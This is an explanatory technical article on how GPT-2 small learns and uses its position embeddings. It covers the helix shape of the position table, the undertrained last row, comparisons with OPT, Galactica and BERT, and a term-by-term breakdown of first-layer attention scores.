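# Learned position embeddings in GPT-2 small and how the model uses them

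## How GPT-2 small is told the order of its tokens

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The word "bank" gets the same vector wherever it appears, because the vector depends only on the token. To represent where the token is, the model adds a second vector, called a position embedding. It has 1,024 of these, one for each position in the longest text it can take in. Their values began as random numbers, and training adjusted them along with all the other numbers in the model.

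### The parts of the model

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four models, the smallest of which is GPT-2 small. It has 12 layers, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, the most it can process at once. The paper lists 117 million parameters (learned numbers), which OpenAI later corrected to 124 million in the notes to its code (DagsHub hosts a copy). For the rest of the design, the paper refers to OpenAI's earlier GPT model, which has 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons in each layer and uses learned position embeddings (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*).

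The position table, W_pos for short, has 1,024 rows and 768 columns. That makes 786,432 numbers, about 0.6% of the model. Rows and positions count from 0 here, so the first token stands at position 0 and the last possible one at position 1023. If e_token is the vector for the token at position i, and p_i is row i of the table, the model starts from

x_i = e_token + p_i

This sum is the first state of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers at each position. Each layer adds its output to the stream without overwriting it, so the position embedding stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary to get its prediction.

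Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Both take their input from the residual stream through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers from each, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned weight and offset to each. The token and position vectors have already been added together by then, so LayerNorm divides both by the same standard deviation, and a larger token vector makes the position vector a smaller share of the result.

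The MLP has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 inputs, passes it through a function that flattens most negative values towards zero, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. An MLP processes each position separately with the same weights, so only the attention heads move information between positions.

A label such as L4H11 means layer 4, head 11, both counted from 0. At every position a head multiplies the normalised stream by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query q, a key k and a value v of 64 numbers each. (GPT-2 also adds constant offsets, which the formulas here leave out.) The attention score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, meaning that the head multiplies the two lists number by number and sums the results, then divides by the square root of 64:

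s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √64

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Because of the exponential, a score that is higher by 1 gives a weight about 2.7 times as large. The head then multiplies each value v_j by its weight a_ij and adds up the results, and a fourth matrix converts the total back to 768 numbers for the residual stream. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, the family of networks that includes GPT-2.

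GPT-2 also applies a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the sum over m above stops at i. The program sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The model is trained to predict the next token, and without the mask it could copy that token from the input.

### What attention loses without positions

Without the position table and the mask, the vector at "bites" would be the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so it would contain nothing about who bit whom. A head at "bites" would compute a score with each of the three tokens, including "bites" itself. The scores would depend only on the token vectors, so they and the weights would be the same in both sentences. The weighted sum would be the same too, because the order of its terms doesn't matter. The MLP would then get the same input in both cases,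 and the same would hold in every later layer.

Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, gives a one-line general proof. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, and let P be a matrix that shuffles rows. Replacing X with PX turns the table of scores S into P S Pᵀ, which contains the same scores with rows and columns rearranged. Softmax works row by row and commutes with this rearrangement. The Pᵀ then cancels against the P in front of the values, which leaves attention(PX) = P attention(X), so shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. Hugging Face's *You could have designed state of the art positional encoding* (2024) illustrates the effect with the sentence "The dog chased another dog". With no mask and no position signal, an attention layer outputs identical vectors for the two occurrences of "dog".

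Adding p_i means that "dog" at position 0 and "dog" at position 2 enter the model as different vectors. It also changes the attention score between two tokens. The query and key are each computed from the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so, ignoring LayerNorm, their product splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) writes out this expansion. The position-with-position term is the same for any text, and it can by itself make a head favour some positions over others.

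### Absolute positions and relative needs

Each row of the table stands for an absolute position, so row 57 always marks the 58th token of the input. Language rarely depends on absolute position. An adjective belongs with the noun beside it whether they appear near position 57 or position 800, and adding a sentence at the front of a document shifts the position of every later token without changing the grammar. A model mostly needs relative position, such as "the token before" or "three tokens back", which GPT-2's design doesn't provide directly. A head that attends to the token before has to give its highest score to position 0 when the query is at position 1, to position 1 when the query is at position 2, and so on through 1,023 pairs, all with the same two matrices, W_Q and W_K.

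Whether this is easy or hard depends on how the rows relate to one another. Take a toy model whose position vectors have only two numbers and lie on a circle, each 30 degrees further round than the last: p_0 = (1, 0), p_1 = (0.87, 0.5), p_2 = (0.5, 0.87), p_3 = (0, 1), p_4 = (−0.5, 0.87). Let W_K leave vectors as they are, and let W_Q turn them back by 30 degrees:

W_Q = [ 0.87  0.5 ; −0.5  0.87 ]

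For a query at position 4, W_Q turns p_4 into (0, 1), which is p_3. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is largest when they point the same way, so the key at position 3 gets the highest score. The table gives the scores, without the division by a square root, and the weights after softmax.

| Key position | Key vector | Score | Weight | Weight if scores are 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
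| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5 | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.87 | 23% | 6% |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 27% | 88% |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.87 | 23% | 6% |

The previous token gets the most attention, but only by a small margin unless the matrices also make the scores larger. The same W_Q works at other positions. For a query at position 5, it produces p_4, so the peak moves to position 4. A single rotation therefore lets the model attend by relative position using embeddings of absolute positions.

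The toy example fails at position 12, where the circle closes and the vector is the same as at position 0. The original transformer avoided this with fixed position vectors made of sines and cosines of many wavelengths, from about 6 positions to about 63,000. The short wavelengths separate neighbouring positions, and the long ones separate distant positions. Vaswani and colleagues chose these functions because a shift by any fixed number of positions is then the same linear operation everywhere, which they expected to make relative attention easy to learn. They also tried a learned table and got nearly identical results on translation. OpenAI used learned tables in its GPT models. A learned table limits the input length, and GPT-2 small's has no row for a 1,025th token. Its rows don't have to follow a regular curve, but after training they lie roughly on a helix.

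Researchers mostly use principal component analysis to find such a shape among 1,024 points in 768 dimensions. The method subtracts the average of all the points, then finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction is a principal component and accounts for a known share of the total variance. When the first two or three account for nearly all of it, plotting the points along them loses little. The method measures only spread, so a direction's share of the variance doesn't show whether any attention head uses it. A head can depend on a direction with very little variance.

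Much of what GPT-2 does depends on attending to the previous token. The best-known example is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. At a token that has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises the probability of that token coming next. If a text mentions "Marta Kowalski" and later has "Marta" again, an induction head makes "Kowalski" a more likely prediction. This requires two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it, so the position of "Kowalski" also holds information about "Marta". The induction head in the later layer matches the current "Marta" to that information and attends to "Kowalski". Elhage and colleagues found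 such heads in small models with two attention layers and never in models with one. The induction head matches tokens by content, at any distance, but it can do so only if an earlier head can locate the previous token.

### The causal mask as a second source of order

The argument about "dog bites man" assumed no mask. With the mask, the token at position 0 can attend only to itself, while the token at position 9 can attend to ten tokens, and this difference alone carries information about position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) credits Tsai and colleagues with showing in 2019 that masked attention does not have the shuffling property. One layer of masked attention helps only a little, because the last token of a text still attends to the same set of earlier tokens whatever their order. From the second layer on, however, each of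 those earlier tokens already carries a summary of what came before it, and those summaries depend on order.

Kazemnejad and colleagues give an explicit construction by which a model without any position vectors can work out absolute position. Let t be the number of tokens available at a position, so that t = i + 1. Suppose one head in the first layer produces the same key for every token. All its scores are then equal, and softmax gives each of the t tokens a weight of 1/t. Suppose also that the head's value vector has a 1 in some slot for the first token of the text and a 0 there for every other token. The weighted sum in that slot comes to

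(1/t) · 1 + (1/t) · 0 + … + (1/t) · 0 = 1/t

The head adds this number to the residual stream. The number is 1 at the first token, 0.5 at the second, and 0.1 at the tenth. An MLP with enough neurons can convert it back into the token's position, t.

The construction relies on a first token that the head can recognise. Many models have a special beginning-of-text token for this. GPT-2's vocabulary has only one special token, which OpenAI used in training to separate documents, and researchers often put it at the start of a prompt as the beginning-of-text token. If they leave it out, the first token is an ordinary one, but in GPT-2 small the head could still recognise it from row 0 of the position table.

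A signal of size 1/t also fades quickly. Between the second and third tokens it drops from 0.5 to 0.33, but between the 1,000th and the 1,001st it changes by only about one millionth. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) argues against treating this signal as equal to explicit position vectors, because a model would need weights that grow rapidly with length to separate neighbouring positions late in a text. The mask therefore helps the model roughly distinguish early positions from late ones, but it is poorly suited to identifying the previous token at position 900.

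The construction proves that such a head can exist, but not that training produces one. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with the mask but no position vectors and got nearly the accuracy of models with a learned table, so models do learn position from the mask somehow. GPT-2 small has both the table and the mask, so when one of its heads or neurons responds to position, the response alone does not show which one causes it.

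### An old model and the newer encoding

GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards, and researchers study it largely for that reason. Its weights are public, it runs on a laptop, and its 144 attention heads are few enough to examine one at a time. Elhage and colleagues argued for starting with the simplest models and working up, and GPT-2 small's handling of position is simple too. Position information enters at one known place, from one matrix that anyone can plot. GPT-3 and Meta's OPT models also use learned absolute position vectors.

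Most newer models handle position differently. In rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced, the model adds nothing to the token vectors. Each head instead rotates its queries and keys, two numbers at a time, by an angle proportional to their position. If θ is the angle per position for one such pair of numbers, and R(α) is a rotation by α, the pair contributes

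q_iᵀ R((j − i)θ) k_j

to the score between positions i and j. Only the distance j − i appears in the rotation, so relative position, which GPT-2 has to extract from its table, is part of the design. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes rotary encoding as the standard choice for modern language models. There are exceptions. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists BLOOM and Falcon, which subtract a penalty from the score that grows with distance, and Kimi K3, which has no explicit position encoding and gets order indirectly from another part of its attention mechanism. None of these models has a position table, so findings about the shape of GPT-2's table have no direct counterpart in them. Induction heads still need some way to locate the previous token, whichever encoding a model uses.

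## The shape of the position table, and why training might produce it

The rows of GPT-2 small's position table lie close to a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving along it. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran principal component analysis on the rows and found that three components account for about 90% of their variance. Plotted along those components, the rows trace the helix in order of position. Rows 0 and 1023 lie off the helix. Row 0 has unusually large values, and Yedidia left it out of the plots.

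The coil is irregular at its early end. When Yedidia dropped the first 100 rows and repeated the analysis on the other 924, the irregularity disappeared and three components covered a substantially larger share of the variance. An analysis of the first 100 rows alone found different directions, along which those rows are widely spaced. Early positions therefore differ from one another partly in directions along which the later rows hardly vary.

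Others had noticed parts of this pattern. A Reddit post pointed out that many columns of the table look like sine waves when plotted against position. Lukas Finnveden saw that the cosine similarity between rows (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) rises and falls periodically. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) went beyond the table and examined the residual stream, averaged over texts and layers. Every pair among the first six principal components showed a clear pattern across positions, so the structure extends beyond the three dimensions of the coil.

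### The algebra of a helix

A helix in three dimensions has the formula

p_t = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ct)

where t is the position, r the radius, ω the angle turned per position and c the distance moved along the axis. In GPT-2 these three coordinates point along three directions of the 768-dimensional space. Each column of the table is then roughly a fixed mixture of cos ωt, sin ωt and t, which is a sine wave on a slope, as in the Reddit post.

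Moving back k positions takes a rotation and a shift:

p_(t−k) = R_k p_t − (0, 0, ck)

R_k = [ cos kω  sin kω  0 ; −sin kω  cos kω  0 ; 0  0  1 ]

Multiplying out the first coordinate gives r(cos kω cos ωt + sin kω sin ωt), which equals r cos ω(t − k). The second coordinate works the same way. Neither R_k nor the shift depends on t, so the same matrices work at every position, as they did for the circle in the toy example.

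Few curves have this property. A post by a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street works out which linear transformations of queries and keys make a score depend only on the gap between two times. A shift by s followed by a shift by t must equal a shift by s + t, which allows only rotations, exponential growth or decay, polynomial growth, and combinations of these. The post is about encodings that act directly on queries and keys, as rotary encoding does, but the same restriction applies to a table in which one fixed linear step takes each row to the next. Exponential growth or decay would spread the rows very unevenly over 1,024 positions. A helix combines rotation with the simplest polynomial growth, a steady drift.

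The dot product of two points on the helix is

p_i · p_j = r² cos ωi cos ωj + r² sin ωi sin ωj + c² ij = r² cos ω(i − j) + c² ij

The cosine term depends only on the distance between the positions and repeats every 2π/ω positions, which is the periodicity Finnveden saw. The drift adds a term that depends on absolute position. The original transformer's fixed sine and cosine vectors have no drift, and *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) cites a proof that their dot products depend only on distance.

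If a head rotates the query back by k positions and ignores the drift, its score is r² cos ω(i − k − j), which peaks at the target position, j = i − k, and again one full turn earlier. The drift can make these peaks unequal, because GPT-2's queries include a constant offset whose product with the key's third coordinate is proportional to j. If this product increases with j, it raises the later peak more. The later peak is also the one nearer to i, because the causal mask blocks attention to positions after i.

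A straight line wouldn't work as well as a helix, although one commenter on Yedidia's post argued that it would, because a line is just a helix that doesn't curve. Moving back k positions along a line is the same shift everywhere. But with r = 0 the score is a linear function of j, so its maximum is at one end of the range. Without LayerNorm, a head using such a table could favour the current token or the first one, but could never give its highest score to the previous token.

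A slowly turning helix barely separates adjacent positions. If it made one turn every 400 positions, for example, cos ω would be 0.99988, and the intended token's score would exceed its neighbours' by about 0.01% of r². A score gap of 1 would require the cosine term to have an amplitude of about 8,000. Such a helix can direct attention to roughly the right region, but the model probably needs some of the variance outside the three main components to pick out a single token.

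### The last row

Row 1023 probably lies off the coil because training barely changed it. Training adjusts a row only to reduce the model's error in predicting next tokens. The model adds row 1023 only to the last token in a full window of 1,024, so no later token can attend to that token. The row can therefore affect only the prediction made at position 1023, which is for a 1,025th token. If the training windows held exactly 1,024 tokens, there was no actual token to compare that prediction with. The row would then get no signal from the text and would stay close to its small random starting values.

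In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found two signs that the last row, 1023, was undertrained. The variance of the 768 numbers within a row is nearly constant over most of the table but much lower in row 1023. They also computed the part of the first layer's attention scores that comes only from position embeddings, leaving out LayerNorm, for queries at the last five positions. The curves for positions 1019 to 1022 largely overlap, while the curve for 1023 is flat and close to zero. Kamoda and colleagues call undertraining a plausible explanation but did not test it by retraining. The explanation depends on how OpenAI cut its training text, because if each window included one extra token, position 1023 would also have had a next token to predict.

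*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, a blog post about a much smaller model, also finds a helix with row 1023 near the origin. It suggests that the row's value may not matter because no later token attends to it. That covers only one of the two routes by which the row could be trained, since a scored prediction at position 1023 would still train it through the token's own query. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, is a milder case. Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, see artifacts of undertraining in its position table after position 128. BERT's developers trained it in two stages, starting with short texts, so its later rows got less training.

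### Other models with learned tables

Yedidia plotted the position embeddings of nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and saw a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest. The Stanford helices are shakier and have more loops, and three components explain less of their variance. Removing the first 100 rows changes them very little, so GPT-2's design doesn't force models to treat early positions specially. Stanford trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's training data, and Yedidia knew of no other difference that might explain the contrast.

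Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared a wider range of models. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of rows and averaged it over pairs the same number of positions apart. The models were GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Galactica models, and CodeParrot, which uses GPT-2's design.

| Model | Training text | Similarity of rows as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Web pages | Smooth periodic rise and fall |
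| OPT 350M | General text | Periodic, much like GPT-2 |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | General text | No periodic pattern |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | Academic papers | Periodic |
| Galactica 6.7B | Academic papers | Close to a steady decline |
| CodeParrot 110M | Python code | Periodic, but unlike GPT-2 small |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | Python code | Different from both CodeParrot 110M and GPT-2 XL |
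| GPT-2 small's design, retrained | Neuroscience articles | Weak decline up to about 450 tokens, then below zero and back to zero |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since OPT is periodic at 350M parameters but not at smaller or larger sizes. The retrained GPT-2 shows that the design doesn't guarantee periodicity either. GPT-2 XL is periodic by this measure, although Yedidia saw barely a helix in that model. Both findings can hold if its oscillations are spread over more than three components.

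Encoder models, which fill in missing words and have no causal mask, also learn wave-like tables. According to Kamoda and colleagues, Yamamoto and Matsuzaki reported in 2023 that RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, learns sinusoidal position embeddings that help it give high attention scores to nearby tokens. *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) reports that the tables of BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT typically use under 10% of the available dimensions. A few slow rotations dominate these tables, and they arose independently in different models. Learned tables can therefore become wave-like without a causal mask. They can also do so without MLP layers, since the two-layer model with a helix has none.

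### Explanations from inside the model

Yedidia's post left open why training produces a helix, and several commenters proposed reasons. The most developed proposal is that a helix makes it easy for the model to look back a fixed number of tokens. Since text depends mostly on relative position, training would favour a table with that property.

Wennberg and Henter (2021) ran the closest thing to a test, on ALBERT. They computed the dot products of all pairs of rows in the position table and arranged them in a square matrix. If the products depend only on distance, every diagonal of this matrix is constant. They then measured the share of the variance among the entries that the best-fitting matrix with constant diagonals explains. This share was higher in the second version of ALBERT, which was trained for longer, than in the first, and versions with a higher share also tended to score better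 on language tasks. The effect of position on ALBERT's first-layer attention also had nearly constant diagonals, with some heads peaking at short distances. Training thus seems to push a table towards encoding relative position. But the comparison between released models shows only a correlation, and dot products can depend on distance alone without the rows forming a helix.

Another proposal is that, if training favours small numbers, the curve of positions has to bend to fit 1,024 distinct rows. Suppose neighbouring rows have to be a distance d apart for the model to tell them apart. On a straight line, the end rows would be about 512d from the middle. One loop of a circle needs a radius of only 163d, and four loops need about 41d, with some drift to keep the loops from overlapping.

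LayerNorm is a possible reason for such a limit. It rescales the sum of the token and position vectors, so only the sum's direction matters. If the token vector has length 1 and the position vector is at right angles to it and grows by 0.01 per position, then at position t the sum has turned by arctan(0.01t) away from the token vector. A step at position 1000 turns the sum only 1/101 as far as a step at position 0. By then the position vector is also ten times as long as the token vector, so little of the token's identity remains after rescaling. Rows on a coil can point in different directions while staying at a moderate length.

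Both arguments are geometrically sound, but the commenters offered them as conjectures, and nobody in the discussion retrained a model without LayerNorm to see whether the coil straightened. Luo and Love's comparison also suggests that none of the three pressures is a full explanation. OPT 125M and Galactica 6.7B also have to find nearby tokens, keep their rows within bounds and pass them through LayerNorm, but their tables lack GPT-2's periodicity. These pressures may explain why a learned table bends, but not why GPT-2's similarities oscillate so strongly.

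### Explanations from the training text

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, start from smoothness instead. They prove that if the dot products between position vectors change gradually, a few slow waves must account for most of them. Let P be the table with its mean row subtracted and let G = P Pᵀ, so that G contains the dot product of every pair of rows. Let T be the number of rows. For n = 0, 1, …, k − 1, let column n of a matrix F hold the wave cos(πn(t + ½)/T) for t from 0 to T − 1. Their Theorem 1 states that some k-by-k matrix B satisfies

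(1/T) ‖G − F B Fᵀ‖ ≤ C_m k^(−m) max |Δ^m G̃|

The left side measures how badly combinations of the k slowest waves reproduce G. On the right, G̃ is G extended by mirror images at its edges to prevent artificial jumps. Δ^m takes differences between neighbouring entries m times along the rows and m times along the columns, scaled to the length of the table, so the largest result is small when G is smooth. C_m is a constant that depends only on m. With m = 2, doubling the number of waves cuts the bound to a quarter. F B Fᵀ has rank at most k, so a smooth G is close to a matrix that needs only k dimensions.

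The theorem explains why a smooth table is both wavy and low-dimensional. It assumes the table is smooth, and it doesn't single out a helix, since a gentle arc would also satisfy it. Song and Zhong attribute the smoothness to the training task, and they tested this by training a transformer on addition instead of language. Slow waves made up about 50% of the position signal in that model, compared with 99% in GPT-2. A version of the addition model with rotary encoding wasn't smooth either, so the roughness doesn't come from using a learned table.

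This result is unsurprising given the two tasks. To add 358 and 467, a model has to pair the 8 with the 7, and attending one digit to the left gives the wrong answer. In prose, neighbouring positions differ much less in their roles. The experiment is the best evidence that the training text affects the shape of the position signal, although a model trained on addition differs from GPT-2 in more than its task.

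The learned signal is smooth, but it differs from the original transformer's fixed vectors. Song and Zhong found that the fixed vectors' dot products spike sharply when a position is compared with itself, while the learned ones vary smoothly there. The learned signal also fits into fewer dimensions and has more of its strength in low frequencies. Halvdansson also found that newly trained tables differ substantially from the fixed ones.

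*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives similar curves for word vectors from a symmetry in text. How often two month names occur near each other depends mainly on how many months apart they are, and the same holds for years. In simple word-embedding models, the dot products of the vectors reproduce these co-occurrence statistics. If the statistics depend only on distance, the vectors must vary as sine waves along their principal components. Months wrap round, so their vectors form a circle, while years have two ends, so theirs form an open curve. Plotting any two components of the open curve against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path traced when one sine wave sets the horizontal position and another sets the vertical. The predictions also matched the vectors for months and years inside large language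 models.

The proof doesn't fully cover GPT-2's position table, because positions have no co-occurrence counts. Its second half still applies, because it needs only dot products that depend on distance, and Wennberg and Henter found that learned tables come close to this. A sine curve in a plot of principal components is therefore weak evidence that the model uses sine waves, since any table with distance-dependent dot products would produce one.

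Karkada and colleagues also work out the case in which similarity falls exponentially with distance. Wave number n, with frequency k_n, then has amplitude

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ² k_n²))

where σ sets how fast the similarity falls. Slower waves always get larger amplitudes, and the similarity itself never oscillates. This could describe a table like that of Galactica 6.7B. In GPT-2 the similarity rises again at larger distances, so some particular wavelength must be stronger than this formula allows.

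In *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, Cirrincione (2026) tries to explain the shape of position encodings by which words tend to appear at each position. In this theory, the best encoding places two positions far apart when their typical words differ, and sine waves are nearly optimal when the typical words change smoothly along the text. The theory suits collections of short texts that all start at position 0, such as the film reviews on which Cirrincione tested it with BERT, though even there a linear distance penalty fitted the word statistics much better than sine waves did. It suits GPT-2 less well. If OpenAI cut its training windows from a continuous stream of documents, as is usual, the words at position 300 were much like those at position 700, and the theory gives little reason for those two rows to differ.

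The cause of the strong oscillation is still unknown. Luo and Love doubt that it reflects the structure of text, such as the length of sentences or paragraphs, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models. They suggest that it may help a model distinguish positions that are far apart, or that it may be an artifact of training. They also trained three GPT-2 models, one on articles in normal order, one on the same articles backwards and one on permuted text, and describe a single pattern of row similarities for all three, which makes the role of word order harder to judge.

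## Position and token in the first layer's attention scores

The weights alone show most of how the first layer uses the position table. When a layer-0 head computes its attention scores, no information has moved between positions yet, so the residual stream at position i is just the token's embedding plus row i of the table. Each score therefore depends only on the current token, the earlier token and their two positions. From layer 1 on, the stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads and neurons, which depend on the rest of the text.

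Kamoda and colleagues used this simplicity to split every first-layer score into six terms. Kazemnejad and colleagues' expansion has four, because it leaves out LayerNorm and the constant offsets. The two additional terms come from the offset each head adds to its queries.

### The six terms

Two of LayerNorm's steps, subtracting the mean and multiplying by the learned weights, are linear, so they can move into the matrices W_Q and W_K. The learned offset can move into the constants b_Q and b_K, which the head adds to its queries and keys anyway. Only the division by the standard deviation σ remains:

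q_i = W_Q (e_i + p_i) / σ_i + b_Q

k_j = W_K (e_j + p_j) / σ_j + b_K

Here e_i is the vector of the token at position i, and σ_i is the standard deviation of the 768 numbers in e_i + p_i.

The key constant b_K has no effect on attention. It adds the same number, q_i · b_K, to the score of every earlier token, and softmax ignores a number added to all scores, since it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The query constant b_Q does matter, because its product with the key differs from one earlier token to the next. With M = W_Qᵀ W_K and u = W_Kᵀ b_Q, and without the part that has no effect, the score is

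8 s_ij = (e_iᵀ M e_j + p_iᵀ M p_j + p_iᵀ M e_j + e_iᵀ M p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (u · e_j + u · p_j) / σ_j

The 8 is the square root of 64 by which the head divides its scores.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the terms add up. Each vector has two numbers, the first for the token and the second for the position. The current token is at position 4, with e_4 = (4, 0) and p_4 = (0, 4). The earlier token is at position 3, with e_3 = (2, 0) and p_3 = (0, 3). Two numbers are too few for a realistic standard deviation, so let every σ be 2. Let

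M = [ 3  −0.1 ; 0.1  1 ] and u = (−1, 4)

The token–token term is then 4 × 3 × 2 / (2 × 2) = 6. The table gives the other terms and those for a second copy of the earlier token at position 1, where the row is (0, 1).

| Term | Formula | Copy at position 3 | Copy at position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token–token | e_iᵀ M e_j / σ_i σ_j | 6 | 6 |
| Position–position | p_iᵀ M p_j / σ_i σ_j | 3 | 1 |
| Position–token | p_iᵀ M e_j / σ_i σ_j | 0.2 | 0.2 |
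| Token–position | e_iᵀ M p_j / σ_i σ_j | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Bias–token | u · e_j / σ_j | −1 | −1 |
| Bias–position | u · p_j / σ_j | 6 | 2 |
| Sum | | 13.9 | 8.1 |
| Score (sum divided by 8) | | 1.74 | 1.01 |

The nearer copy gets about twice the weight of the farther one. Their sums differ by 5.8. The bias–position term adds 4 to this difference and the position–position term adds 2, while the token–position term subtracts 0.2. The token–token term is as large as any, but it is the same for both copies, so it doesn't affect which gets more attention.

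### A slope and a wave

In GPT-2 small, the bias–position term rises steadily with position, except at the two ends of the position embedding table, in both heads that Kamoda and colleagues show in their main figures, L0H1 and L0H7. A rising term favours recent tokens because the causal mask stops a query from attending to later positions. For example, a query at position 200 can attend only to positions up to 200, and the term is highest at the most recent of these.

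If the slope is m, the term is mj plus a constant. Subtracting mi from all of this query's scores doesn't change the weights and leaves −m(i − j), a penalty proportional to distance. BLOOM's designers built such a penalty into the model, whereas GPT-2's results from training, through a constant vector in the queries and a table of absolute positions. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no such constant in their queries, so they can't produce a slope this way.

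*Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1*, a separate analysis of the weights, finds the same upward slope in most of the 12 heads. The slope is steepest in L0H3 and L0H7, followed by L0H4. L0H5 is the clear exception because its bias terms favour the first position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that the query constant also favours the first position in layers 4 to 11.

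The position–position term rises and falls as the key gets further from the query. In Kamoda and colleagues' plot for a query at position 500, it is high for nearby tokens and rises again further back, as the dot product of points on a helix does. The slope from the bias terms usually outweighs these distant peaks. In L0H0, according to *Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1*, the position–position term for a query at position 500 favours keys near position 150 over the most recent tokens by about 3, but the bias terms favour the most recent tokens by more than 20.

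Softmax then removes most of the remaining wave. A distant peak whose total score is 3 below the highest gets about 5% (e^−3) of the highest weight. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two position terms and applied softmax, nearly all the weight went to nearby tokens and the wave almost disappeared. The table's periodicity therefore has little direct effect on where these heads attend, although the wave adds to the slope near the query.

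### When the tokens matter more

The two position terms predict how a head would attend if token identity had no effect. Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction with the actual attention weights on OpenWebText for queries at position 500. L0H7's actual weights were close to the prediction, with most of its attention on the nearest tokens.

L0H1 did not match, because it attends mostly to the current token. Its token–token term is largest when the two tokens are identical. In a random sample of tokens, this term ranged from −47 to 127, while the position–position term ranged from about −40 to 0. After division by 8, a term of 127 adds almost 16 to the score, which multiplies the weight by several million. The current token always matches itself, so it usually gets most of the attention unless the same token appeared earlier.

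In L0H7 the token–token term has a smaller range, from −35 to 31, and is high for tokens that belong together. GPT-2's vocabulary splits "sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". With "iens" as the current token, the two highest values among all 50,257 tokens are for " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". With " Jackson", the highest values include " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". The token terms favour a plausible first half and the position terms favour a nearby one, so together they let the head join the pieces of a word or name, which Kamoda and colleagues call detokenization.

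The slope limits how far back such a match can be. If one token's terms exceed another's by x, and the position terms fall by m per token of distance, the first token gets more attention only if it is less than x/m positions further back. An advantage of 10 offsets 100 positions at a slope of 0.1, but only 10 positions at a slope of 1. A steep slope therefore suits a head that joins word pieces, and a shallow one suits a head that gathers words from a whole paragraph.

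The slope also determines how the weights fall off. When a score drops by a fixed amount per position, the weight shrinks by a fixed factor per position, so it decays exponentially. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* finds this pattern in six heads, whose attention fades over roughly 50 tokens. The post treats their combined output as a weighted bag of recent tokens, which the model can use to recognize, for example, that a text is in Spanish or about religion. The table compares the two posts' accounts of each head.

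| Layer-0 heads | *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* | *Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1* |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Join known word pieces; attend mainly to the previous 5 tokens | Complete words and names; steep slopes |
| 0, 2, 8 | Gather context over about 50 tokens | Attend to words that clarify the context |
| 6 | Gathers context over about 50 tokens | Completes foreign names and code; shallower slope |
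| 9 | Gathers context over about 50 tokens | May help establish the scope of the text |
| 10 | Gathers context, with some attention to duplicates | Attends to identical or similar tokens, preferring recent ones |
| 1 | Attends to nearby duplicates | Attends to duplicates, preferring recent ones |
| 5 | Attends to duplicates almost regardless of distance | Attends to duplicates, preferring early ones |
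| 11 | Unclear | Possibly clarifies context |

The posts agree on which heads join word pieces and which two mainly match duplicates. They disagree most about heads 6, 9 and 10, whose function is harder to infer from the position pattern.

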